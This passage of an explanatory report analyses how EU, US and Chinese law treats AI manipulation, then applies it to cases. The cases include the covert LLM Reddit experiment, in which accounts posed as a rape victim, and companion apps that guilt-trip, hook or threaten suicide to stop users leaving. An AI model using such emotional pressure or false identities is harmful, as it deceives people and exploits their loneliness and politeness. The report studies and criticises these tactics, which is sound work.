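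The Commission thinks the ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques can apply even if no human intended the manipulation, though the word suggests otherwise. A system can learn such techniques from its training data, or because they earn good ratings from users. Incidental manipulative behaviour is exempt if the developer has taken suitable precautions. A company facing a fine of 7 per cent of its turnover would surely argue that "purposefully" requires human intent, and it could quote the Commission's own advice to interpret the bans narrowly.

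The EU AI Act's ban can cover influence that people notice. The original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, but amendments from the European Parliament led to a ban on manipulative and deceptive ones too, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. An explanatory passage in the Act extends the ban to cases where people know that something is influencing them but cannot control or resist it, which avoids the main weakness of defining manipulation as hidden influence.

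To assess distortion, an authority would normally ask how the technique is likely to affect an average member of the targeted group. If the message is tailored to one person, the authority can consider its likely effect on that person instead. The authority does not have to wait until somebody has acted on the message.

The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Authorities should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. But the Commission adds that the effect on each individual must be significant. Manipulation that took $3 from each person would probably not meet this condition, even if it affected a million people.

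Article 5(1)(b) covers AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". It also requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but not an impaired ability to make an informed decision, because the people it protects may already find such decisions difficult. In one of the Commission's examples, software aims adverts for predatory loans at desperate people in low-income postcodes. Extreme poverty, heavy debt and temporary unemployment can all count as a specific social or economic situation, but loneliness does not, since anyone may experience it. Article 5(1)(a) might still cover a system that exploits lonely people.

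A fixed list of vulnerabilities gives businesses some certainty. An unscrupulous lender could always find poor neighbourhoods without AI, but profiling also makes it possible to find people in a passing state, such as a low mood on a Sunday. The list leaves out most of those states.

### What the Commission calls lawful persuasion

The European Commission describes persuasion as influence that is open about the AI system's aims, gives accurate information and leaves people able to evaluate it. It may appeal to emotions as well as reason. A business is persuading customers if it analyses their emotions with their knowledge to serve them better, but manipulating them if it secretly infers their emotions so that it can offer more expensive products when they are most likely to buy. Even subliminal techniques can be acceptable if users understand and freely agree to them, as in an app that uses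 them to teach a foreign language.

The Commission's contrast between persuasion and manipulation works less well when it comes to who benefits. It associates persuasion with "benefits for both parties" and manipulation with benefits for the manipulator alone, but an honest salesman can talk someone into a purchase she regrets, and a friend can manipulate someone for her own good.

The example of secretly inferred emotions closely resembles the Sunday-night message. But the storage company would probably not be breaking the AI Act, because the ban doesn't cover manipulation without significant harm. The table applies Article 5(1)(a) to the message and two variations.

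| | Subscription offer timed to a low mood | Ruinous loan offered at the same moment | Open threat to delete the only copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative technique | Probably | Probably | Doubtful, since nothing is hidden |
| Impaired ability to make an informed decision | Arguable | Arguable | Doubtful, since Ines understands her choice |
| Decision she would not otherwise have taken | Perhaps | Perhaps | Yes |
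| Significant harm from that decision | No | Yes | No, if she pays a few dollars a month |
| Banned | No | Possibly | Probably not |

The threat is the only clear case of coercion in the table, and it is hard to fit into Article 5. An authority might still try to apply it, because the Commission mentions coercion as something that can distort behaviour, but consumer law would be easier to use.

### Platforms, adverts and feeds

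Article 25 of the DSA prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially distort or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It has no harm threshold. A "platform" is a service that publishes what its users provide, such as a social network or a marketplace, so a company that stores private files is normally exempt. Article 25 also excludes practices that consumer or data protection law already covers, a gap that the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) calls deliberate.

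In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the DSA. One was the design of its blue checkmark, which anyone could buy. The Commission found that this misled users about whether X had verified who was behind an account.

The DSA also regulates what platforms do with profiles:

- They may not target adverts using profiling based on sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or political opinions.
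- They may not show adverts based on profiling to users who they are reasonably certain are children.
- They must explain the main criteria by which their recommender systems rank content.
- The largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must offer a version of each recommender that does not use profiling.

A regulator can enforce the advertising bans without showing that an advert influenced anyone. The bans do not stop a platform from timing an advert to an adult's mood, unless mood counts as sensitive data.

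### Consent, profiling and inferred data

Under the GDPR, the storage company needs a legal basis for estimating Ines's mood, even if it never sends her a message. If it relies on her consent, the company must prove that she gave it freely and knew what she was agreeing to, and its vague terms of service would not be enough to prove this.

*Meta Platforms* (2023) concerned Facebook combining its own data with data from other websites and apps. The EU's Court of Justice held that a company's dominant position doesn't automatically make users' consent invalid, but is an important factor in deciding whether they gave it freely. Users must be able to refuse data processing that the service doesn't need without losing the service. If necessary, the company may charge an appropriate fee for an equivalent version without that processing. The Court also held that Facebook's commercial interest couldn't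 justify such extensive profiling for adverts without consent, as the European Commission notes.

Meta offered its European users a choice between a paid subscription and personalised adverts. In April 2025, the European Commission fined it €200 million for this under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms. In the Commission's view, Meta should have offered an equivalent version of the service that used less personal data. This suggests that such a choice can be unlawful pressure even when it is not coercion, since users who refused profiling could still have paid or left.

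The GDPR gives extra protection to sensitive data, including health data, and the EU Court of Justice has interpreted this broadly enough to cover many inferences. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, it held that publishing the name of an official's partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation and so counted as processing sensitive data. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it treated customers' orders for pharmacy medicines as health data, even though a customer might have been buying them for somebody else. It also said in *Meta Platforms* that the protection applies whether or not the information is correct, so a company could not avoid it by showing that its mood detector is wrong about most of the people it flags.

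A prediction that someone is depressed is almost certainly health data, but it is less clear whether the same is true of a prediction that she will feel a bit low this Sunday, and no ruling settles the question. The storage company's lawyers would argue that everyone has bad evenings. Ines's lawyers could reply that a two-year record of her bad evenings reveals a good deal about her mental health.

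The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court held that a credit score can be such a decision if lenders rely heavily on it. Choosing the hour of a storage offer probably doesn't have a significant enough effect. But Ines can tell any company to stop profiling her for direct marketing, and it has to comply, though she would first have to suspect that it was profiling her.

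### Unfair commercial practices

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005) fits the storage company's case best. It applies to every business that deals with consumers. A practice is unfair if it falls short of the care expected of a professional and is likely to make an average consumer take a decision she would not otherwise have taken. A regulator does not have to prove intent, harm or a purchase. The average consumer is reasonably observant, but in *Compass Banca* (2024) the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair her judgement.

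The directive also prohibits misleading practices and "aggressive" ones. Aggressive practices use harassment, coercion or undue influence, which means exploiting a position of power to put pressure on a consumer without necessarily threatening her. When assessing them, a court considers several factors that could have been written for Ines:

| What the court considers | What the storage company might do |
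|---|---|
| Threats to do something the trader has no legal right to do | Threaten to delete the only copies |
| Disproportionate barriers to leaving or switching | Allow downloads of only ten files at a time |
| Exploiting a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair judgement | Time an offer to a low mood, if the mood is grave enough |

The directive therefore covers both manipulation and coercion. It also blacklists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, including falsely claiming that an offer will last only a very short time. The invented deadline ("free accounts close tonight") would be unlawful regardless of how customers reacted.

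The Sunday-night message isn't on the blacklist, and an ordinary low mood may not be grave enough to make the message an aggressive practice. A regulator could still argue that secretly timing offers to customers' moods falls short of professional care and is likely to change what they buy. That argument seems good, but the regulator would need evidence from inside the company, and the result would be uncertain.

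### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed to replace the directive with a regulation called the Digital Fairness Act. As of early December 2026, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, both still had to agree to the proposal and could change it considerably. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the regulation would apply 12 months after entering into force.

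Article 10 would prohibit any business, not just platforms, from using online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The proposal also blacklists ten dark patterns. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), written by an adviser to the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), mentions fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and deliberately complicated ways to refuse. The ban would also cover false claims that a product has almost sold out, according to the Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026). The Commission could add to the blacklist without a new law and, in some cross-border cases, fine companies up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

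Several of these practices resemble the designs that nearly quadrupled acceptance in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment. Many of the practices may already be illegal. Apple, Google and TikTok told the Commission before the proposal that existing law addresses such harms, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. Domínguez de Olazábal agrees that it often does, but points out that the practices have spread anyway. A blacklist may forbid little that is new, but it spares regulators a complex assessment of each design.

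Article 17 of the proposal covers addictive design, meaning features that encourage compulsive or excessive use. Its examples include autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks that reward daily use, and certain interactions with AI. Companies would mainly have to let users turn these features off. The Commission considered requiring them to be off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models.

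Domínguez de Olazábal compares the off switch to cookie banners, which left users to protect themselves through repeated, tiresome menus. Among respondents to the Commission's consultation who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58 per cent preferred to opt in to these features. EDRi had asked for more in *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (EDRi, 2026), including a presumption that addictive design is unfair when it removes cues to stop or profiles people's emotions.

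Critics of regulation object to the whole category. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that the Commission cites no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction. It says defining such features by "compulsive" or "excessive" use would raise the question of whether books and television are addictive too. *Addictive online design* (2026), by the Commission's own scientists at the Joint Research Centre, also acknowledges gaps and debate in the evidence.

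ITIF has a point that the word "addictive" suggests a medical condition, which the evidence may not support. But a consumer law can apply without a diagnosis. A healthy person who meant to watch for ten minutes and stayed for two hours may still have a fair complaint about the design. "Excessive" is harder to apply, because somebody has to decide how much is too much. The user's own intention would be a better standard than an official's view of how people should spend their time.

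The proposed EU Digital Fairness Act confirms that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision", the kind of decision consumer law protects (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). A feed that keeps someone scrolling could therefore be unfair under the Act even if she never buys anything.

The proposal's supporters disagree about vulnerability. It would cover disability, age, credulity, and any "circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome this as recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances as well as from belonging to a category. Domínguez de Olazábal thinks the threshold is too high, because exhaustion or loneliness can change how someone responds to commercial pressure without being especially grave. Her argument is stronger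 in the case of profiling, because a company that waits for the right moment can profit from quite mild distress.

The option preferred in the Commission's impact assessment included a ban on personalised adverts that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities, which may be the rule that matters most for Ines. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog reports that Article 12 of the proposal omits this ban and restricts only profiling that uses sensitive data or targets people the company is reasonably certain are minors. The storage company might still break the general prohibition on manipulative interfaces, but the proposal would not specifically ban what it did.

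### The KIDS Act

The Commission had proposed a separate law for children, the KIDS Act, on 17 September 2026. It was also still a proposal on 1 December, when *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) observed that the two proposals were the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

The EU's proposed KIDS Act would bar children under 13 from social media and limit those aged 13 and 14 to an hour a day, with fines of up to 6 per cent, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s*. Providers of AI companions that minors can use would also have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", according to Roeingh (2026) in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* The same would apply to many general-purpose chatbots.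 Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, Euractiv reports in *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

Unlike the AI Act's test, this one concerns how a product is likely to affect a child's attachment, whether or not it distorted a particular decision. Roeingh asks where engagement ends and dependency begins, and how a company could test for a harm that may take months to emerge. A developer could at least check whether its chatbot discourages children from leaving or from talking to other people. Such checks would miss a child who becomes dependent on a chatbot that is simply kind and always available.

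The proposal also overlaps with existing rules. The DSA already requires platforms to give minors a high level of privacy, safety and security, and the Commission issued more than 60 pages of guidelines on this in July 2025, as Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* The guidelines recommend turning off streaks, autoplay and push notifications by default, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*. Children would therefore get protection that the Commission declined to propose for adults.

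### What regulators and juries have done

The first completed DSA case on addictive design concerned TikTok Lite, an app that gave users points for watching videos and inviting friends. The Commission opened an investigation in April 2024. That August, TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU permanently, and paid no fine.

In a larger case, concerning TikTok's main app, the Commission reached a preliminary finding on 6 February 2026 that features such as infinite scroll breach the DSA because they can put users into "autopilot mode". *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok could have to change its design or pay up to 6 per cent of its parent company's worldwide turnover. TikTok can contest the preliminary finding, which it called "categorically false". In July, the EU demanded a "youth mode"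 to protect children from infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations (South China Morning Post, *EU demands 'youth mode' to protect children from addictive social media features*, 2026).

In these cases the Commission relies on the duty of the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks. It does not have to show that a particular user was deceived or lost money. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) still consider the DSA too narrow and too weakly enforced, because manipulative and addictive designs are a predictable result of business models that depend on engagement.

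The largest payment came from an American case about much older tactics. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon in 2023, alleging that it had enrolled people in its Prime subscription without proper consent and deliberately made cancelling difficult. Cancelling took four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, a process that staff called "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. Amazon settled in September 2025, a few days into the trial, for $2.5 billion, made up of a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million customers. The company admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to provide a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel.

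The FTC relied mainly on a 2010 law that requires online sellers to disclose a subscription's terms before taking billing details, obtain informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges. A regulator can apply these rules without a theory of manipulation. Given the result, Sunstein's proposal to start with specific practices that take people's money looks sensible.

American lawsuits over social media design are more ambitious, and the plaintiffs have to prove more. US law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the plaintiffs blame features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman who said she had become addicted to their services as a child, and awarded her $6 million in total. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. The same week, a New Mexico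 jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law, in a case about whether it had misled the public about children's safety.

The two verdicts required different kinds of proof. In Los Angeles, the plaintiff had to show that the companies' carelessness was a substantial cause of her harm, despite everything else going on in her life. New Mexico did not have to trace the harm to each child, and it recovered over 60 times as much. One jury's view of one person's history is also weak evidence of whether the same features harm most users.

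### Rules for companion chatbots

Laws on companion chatbots mostly require disclosure and emergency procedures. Under New York's law, in effect since November 2025, operators must tell users at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours afterwards that they are not talking to a human. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts.

California's companion chatbot law took effect in January 2026. Operators must disclose that a chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could be misled. Every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break, and they must take steps to prevent these users from being shown sexually explicit content. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. An earlier version of the bill also targeted unpredictable rewards that encourage more use, but legislators removed that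 provision.

Many users already know that a chatbot is not human, so a reminder doesn't correct a false belief for them. Someone who has talked to a companion chatbot every evening for a year usually knows what it is and is attached to it anyway. The notices that worked in Smith and colleagues' experiment instead told people the chatbot's goal and methods.

Draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 would forbid providers of human-like AI services from aiming to replace users' social lives, control their psychology or make them dependent. After two hours of continuous use, the service would have to remind the user to pause. Providers would also have to assess users' emotions and dependence, and intervene in extreme cases.

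To fulfil that last duty and protect lonely users, a company would need the same kind of emotional profile that another company might use to exploit them. But European law restricts inferring such profiles. A compromise might allow a company to look for signs of crisis but prohibit it from using the result for sales or engagement. Enforcing this would require inspecting how the company uses its data.

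### Intent, concealment, distortion or harm

The laws differ most in what an authority or plaintiff has to prove.

| Rule | Intent | Concealment | Distorted decision | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, manipulation | No, on the Commission's reading | No | Yes | Significant, actual or likely |
| AI Act, listed vulnerabilities | No | No | Yes | Significant, actual or likely |
| DSA, deceptive interfaces | No | No | Yes, or deception or manipulation | No |
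| Unfair practices, general rule | No | No | Likely is enough | No |
| Unfair practices, blacklist | Usually no | Only for some practices | No | No |
| GDPR, consent to profiling | No | No | No | No |
| US negligence suit | No, carelessness is enough | No | No, but the design must contribute to the harm | Yes, to the plaintiff |

None of these rules makes intent a general requirement, so companies that let software find its own methods cannot rely on having meant no harm, though intent or knowledge can still affect the size of the penalty. Unlike Susser and colleagues, none of the rules defines manipulation by concealment alone. The rules differ mainly on harm. Among the European laws, only the AI Act sets a threshold for it, and the Commission points out that consumer law has no comparable one.

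This leaves a fairly small gap in commerce. The AI Act permits the Sunday-night message, but the company may well have broken data protection law by inferring Ines's mood, and a consumer authority could challenge how the company used that inference.

These laws cover political manipulation less well. Consumer law protects decisions about buying and using products, so it does not cover the choice of a party. EU rules on political advertising have required explicit consent for targeting with personal data since October 2025, and forbid profiling based on sensitive data. Because these rules apply to advertising, they might not cover a chatbot whose owner quietly steers users towards a favourite party without selling that influence. Article 5 of the AI Act could apply in principle, but an authority would have to explain why voting for that party was a significant harm. If the chatbot's owner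 ran a very large platform, the Commission could treat the steering as a risk to elections, which the DSA requires such platforms to assess and reduce. Smaller companies do not have that duty.

Lonely adults are in a similar position, because the AI Act does not list loneliness as a vulnerability and the KIDS Act would protect only minors. A companion that keeps an adult talking for five hours a night may break no specific rule. The Commission says the AI Act's ban does not cover, for example, a companion whose human-like design makes users more engaged without causing unhealthy attachment. If users become dependent and suffer serious psychological harm, Article 5(1)(a) can apply. Until then, an adult's best protection in the EU would probably be the rules on unfair commercial practices, provided a court accepts that staying in the conversation is a decision those rules protect.

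## How do these tests sort real cases?

Ines is invented, so nobody can dispute what the storage company did to her. In real cases, a company or research team usually holds the records, and people often disagree about what happened before they even consider whether it was manipulation.

Shaheed's factors and the theories of coercion suggest five questions to ask about any case:

1. Did the person know about the influence and consent to it?
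2. Did the influencer use a vulnerability?
3. How unequal was the power between them?
4. Did the person keep an acceptable way to refuse?
5. Did anyone come to harm?

A "no" to the fourth question points to coercion. The first three help tell manipulation from persuasion, but none is enough on its own. Harm affects how much anyone should mind, but it is not part of the working definition of either.

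### AI dialogues about conspiracy theories

Goel (2025) recounts in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* that many researchers have doubted that facts change minds, because people tend to defend beliefs tied to their identity. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested whether facts can change minds in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to talk them out of the belief, then answered that evidence over three rounds of conversation.

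Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average and had not recovered two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged 127 true, one misleading and none false. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, supported a related study. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* reports that fact-based conversations with a chatbot durably reduced such beliefs and led participants to view Jews more favourably.

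Participants in Costello and colleagues' study had agreed to take part in research and knew they were talking to an AI, which openly disagreed with them. It responded to the evidence they had given and did not exploit their moods or fears. They could stop, and nothing in the study suggests that losing a false belief harmed them.

The fact-checker's result matters a good deal because the fact-heavy models in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were often wrong. Here, the participants could not verify most of what they read, but they would have been right to believe it, so this case is clearly persuasion.

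### The Reddit experiment

Members of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply makes them reconsider, they award it a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich used semi-automated accounts to post comments there without telling anyone that language models were writing them. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas.

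For some posts, a model first read the author's last 100 posts and comments and inferred their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The software then drafted 16 replies, another model chose the best in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner after a delay, typically about 15 minutes. The researchers reviewed each comment for harmful content. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the instructions for the profiling step, which falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

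In a draft that they later took offline, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers give these success rates:

| Who wrote the comment | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI with the author's inferred traits | 18% |
| AI with only the post | 17% |
| AI trained on the forum's past successes | 9% |
| Human users | 3% |

The human figure includes people who wrote only a quick line, but the researchers also compared individual users. The comments based on inferred traits did better than about 98 per cent of the forum's experienced debaters. The rates cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts the accounts answered, because the researchers excluded posts that had since disappeared. A delta shows only that someone publicly conceded a point that day, not what they believed a month later.

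The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment afterwards. In April 2025 the moderators made it public and complained to the university. The university's ethics commission gave the principal investigator a formal warning but considered the risks minimal, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit banned the accounts and announced "formal legal demands". The researchers apologised and promised not to publish the results or use the data again, as Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports.

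Some facts remain in dispute. The researchers wrote that the university's ethics committee had approved the study. The university said the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and had given the researchers non-binding advice to inform participants as much as possible and obey the platform's rules. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university also said that the lead researcher had left before the study began, so responsibility lay with the researchers. The draft describes users who never suspected an AI, but Reddit told Research Live that it had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure.

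The users had asked strangers to try to change their minds, but did not know that these strangers were software, that the software had sometimes profiled them, or that they were in an experiment. They had agreed to argue with people, on a forum whose rules banned AI comments.

The false identities are the best evidence of manipulation. The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Many arguments on the forum do not depend on who makes them. For example, one member proposed higher pay for teachers of shortage subjects, and a reply that this would cause resentment among colleagues is equally strong whoever writes it. But "I am a sexual assault survivor" was offered as evidence, and a reader who changed her mind because of it relied on an invented experience.

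The answers to the other questions are milder. The profiles listed ordinary traits rather than weaknesses, and using them made no clear difference to the success rate. The researchers knew far more than the users did, but had no hold over them, and anyone could ignore a comment. The commission and Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, took different views on harm. Fiesler called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen and said the reaction on Reddit showed it had done harm. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried about the forum itself, where people may now wonder whether they are arguing with a bot.

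The comments that relied on a false identity were clearly manipulative. Those that made an ordinary argument under a pseudonym were probably manipulative too, because the author's identity mattered to the forum, which had a rule about it, though readers could still see the reasons and reject them. None of the comments were coercive.

### Companion apps when users say goodbye

AI companions are chatbots that act as a friend or partner. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) cites a count of 337 active apps in July 2025, up from 16 in 2022. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what six popular apps did when a user tried to leave. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye.

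The researchers judged 59 per cent of PolyBuzz's replies manipulative, 57 per cent of Talkie's, 31 per cent of Replika's, 26.5 per cent of Character.ai's and 13.5 per cent of Chai's. The average for these five was 37.4 per cent. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies. Replika told the magazine Wired that it designs its companion to let users log off easily, and Character.ai said that it had not reviewed the study.

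To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then send a prewritten farewell. The companion answered with a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the farewell | Extra seconds in the chat | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
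|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Says it has "one more thing" to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in words | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

Some of the extra messages are unsurprising, since a person told there is one more thing will usually ask what it is. Curiosity kept these people in the conversation, and anger led many of the others to answer back. People did not report staying because they enjoyed it. Of 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite about it, and one offered to return after eight that evening.

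Michal Luria, who studies chatbots, points out in Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that users of these apps nearly always know they are talking to software. They can also see the plea, but they may miss its purpose, especially when it only makes them curious. De Freitas says in the same interview that people are bad at detecting this tactic. His own data suggest they are a little better at it than that, since readers rated the "one more thing" reply as more manipulative than a plain goodbye, although it did not make them any keener to quit.

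The replies exploit politeness, curiosity and the wish not to hurt anyone, which most people have, and probably loneliness in some regular users. The company controls everything the companion writes and often profits from longer use, but a casual user can close the app without losing much. Lasting harm is unproven. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, in a 21-day trial with 183 people, daily chats with a companion had no overall effect on loneliness and word games were more habit-forming. The trial tested companion use in general, not the effect of pleas made when a user tries to leave.

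Appeals such as "I exist solely for you" are clearly manipulation, because they give a person no honest reason to stay. The case for calling the replies manipulation is weaker for the apps with the highest rates, PolyBuzz and Talkie, because they offer many different characters and the researchers picked from the popular ones. Someone who chooses to talk to a possessive vampire character has arguably agreed to be told that she may not leave. De Freitas and colleagues also do not know whether the companies designed the replies or whether they resulted from the models' training, though Flourish shows that a company can avoid them.

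Even the reply that describes grabbing the user's arm is not coercion, since the grab is imaginary and the button that ends the chat still works. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), which reports interviews with 16 young adults about their romantic relationships with AI companions, includes a harder case. One companion threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up. Between people, such a threat can leave the partner with no choice that feels acceptable. On Nozick's account, it coerces only someone who finds it credible and stays because of it, so it could coerce a user who half believes the companion can suffer, but not one who thinks of it as a program. How many people receive such threats is unknown, because the study recruited partly from people who had posted about their relationships online.

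### Facebook and insecure teenagers

People still disagree about the basic facts of this case. In 2017, The Australian newspaper obtained a 23-page Facebook document marked "Confidential: Internal Only". Two Facebook executives in Australia had written it, and it was reportedly part of a pitch to a major bank, according to SFist (2017), an American news site. Ponsford reports in *Duopoly* that it described how Facebook could monitor posts, pictures and other activity to work out when young people felt "stressed", "defeated" or "a failure". Some of them were only 14. The document also mentioned "moments when young people need a confidence boost".

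Facebook confirmed that the document was real, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report reveals Facebook document that could help advertisers target insecure kids* (2017). But the company called the newspaper's account misleading and said Facebook "does not offer tools to target people based on their emotional state", The Express Tribune reports. It said the work used anonymous, aggregated data to research how people express themselves, and that nobody had used it to target adverts.

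Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director, contradicted this in April 2025. She told a United States Senate subcommittee that the company had identified when teenagers felt worthless or helpless and shared this with advertisers. Meta said her testimony was false.

Because sellers have every reason to exaggerate, a sales pitch is poor evidence of what software can do and better evidence of what the seller thought a bank would want to buy.

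If the company used the method, most of the questions are easy to answer, though nobody has measured the harm. The teenagers did not know, and agreeing to Facebook's general terms at 14 is hardly consent to this. The method would have selected them because they were vulnerable. The company would have known things about them that their parents did not, and they would have known nothing comparable about the company. They could still have ignored the adverts, so it would not have been coercion.

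Using the research to target adverts at teenagers would be about as clear a case of manipulation as any in this field. If Facebook's account is right, nobody was manipulated because no teenager saw an advert as a result of the research, although staff had prepared material inviting a client to try it. Whether Facebook manipulated anyone therefore remains an open question. A privacy complaint would not depend on the answer, because it could concern the analysis itself.

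### Ride-hailing drivers

Uber needs drivers on the road when passengers want rides, but it treats most drivers as independent and cannot order them to work. A New York Times investigation, summarised in *Uber Is Using Psychological Tricks to Influence Its Drivers* (Shen, 2017), found that hundreds of social and data scientists had worked for the company, testing methods borrowed from video games and other ways of influencing drivers.

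The newspaper gave several examples. A driver who tried to log off might see that he was $10 short of earning $330, a target he had not set. Some male managers texted drivers under a woman's name, because the mostly male drivers responded better. Consultants for Lyft, Uber's rival, found that drivers were more willing to switch to busy hours when told what they were losing by staying away than when told what they could gain. Lyft decided not to use this approach.

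Uber did not deny the practices. A spokesman said the company showed drivers where demand was high and offered them incentives, but that any driver could stop work by tapping a button.

Drivers can see a message about a target, but not the experiments that led to it. The sum is accurate, and a driver who wants to earn $330 may be glad of the reminder. But the number matters only because people dislike stopping just short of a goal. Under Klenk's account, the message is manipulative if Uber would have shown whatever number kept drivers working, and its use of hundreds of researchers suggests that it was looking for such a number. Under Noggle's, it depends on whether the driver keeps working against his own better judgement. The targets were probably manipulative. The use of invented women certainly was, because it was plainly deceptive, and Susser and colleagues were equally sure that the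 maps mixing real with predicted demand were manipulative.

Most people share this vulnerability, but the power is more unequal than in any other case except perhaps Facebook's. Uber decides which rides to offer a driver and on what terms, and it can close the driver's account. Drivers may also lose by working longer. More cars on the road mean shorter waits for passengers but more idle time for each driver, so a message that is good for Uber can be bad for drivers as a group. How much the messages themselves harm anyone is unknown.

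Uber's point about the button is a good but limited answer to a charge of coercion. A driver who ignores the message loses only the fares he would have earned. The answer would fail if logging off affected which rides he got the next day, and it is weaker for a driver who has borrowed money to buy the car. On the facts reported in 2017, this was probably not coercion.

### The verdicts side by side

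| | Knew and agreed? | Vulnerability used? | Power gap | Acceptable way to refuse? | Harm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy dialogues | Yes | No | Moderate, in knowledge | Yes | None known | Persuasion (firm) |
| Reddit experiment | To debate, not to AI or false identities | Not clearly | Moderate, in knowledge | Yes | Disputed | Manipulation (firm for false identities, otherwise probable) |
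| Companion apps | Knew it was AI, often not the purpose | Yes | Small to large, depending on attachment | Usually | Lasting harm unproven | Manipulation (firm for emotional appeals); coercion possible in rare cases |
| Facebook, if used | No | Yes | Large | Yes | Unmeasured | Manipulation (firm in principle, facts disputed) |
| Ride-hailing | Partly | Yes, a common one | Large | Yes, for most drivers | Unmeasured | Manipulation (probable for targets, firm for false identities) |

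The table omits effect size because it would sort the cases badly. The conspiracy dialogues changed beliefs substantially and were the most honest of the five cases. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that a chatbot arguing covertly for eight weeks moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36.

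### When the questions give different answers

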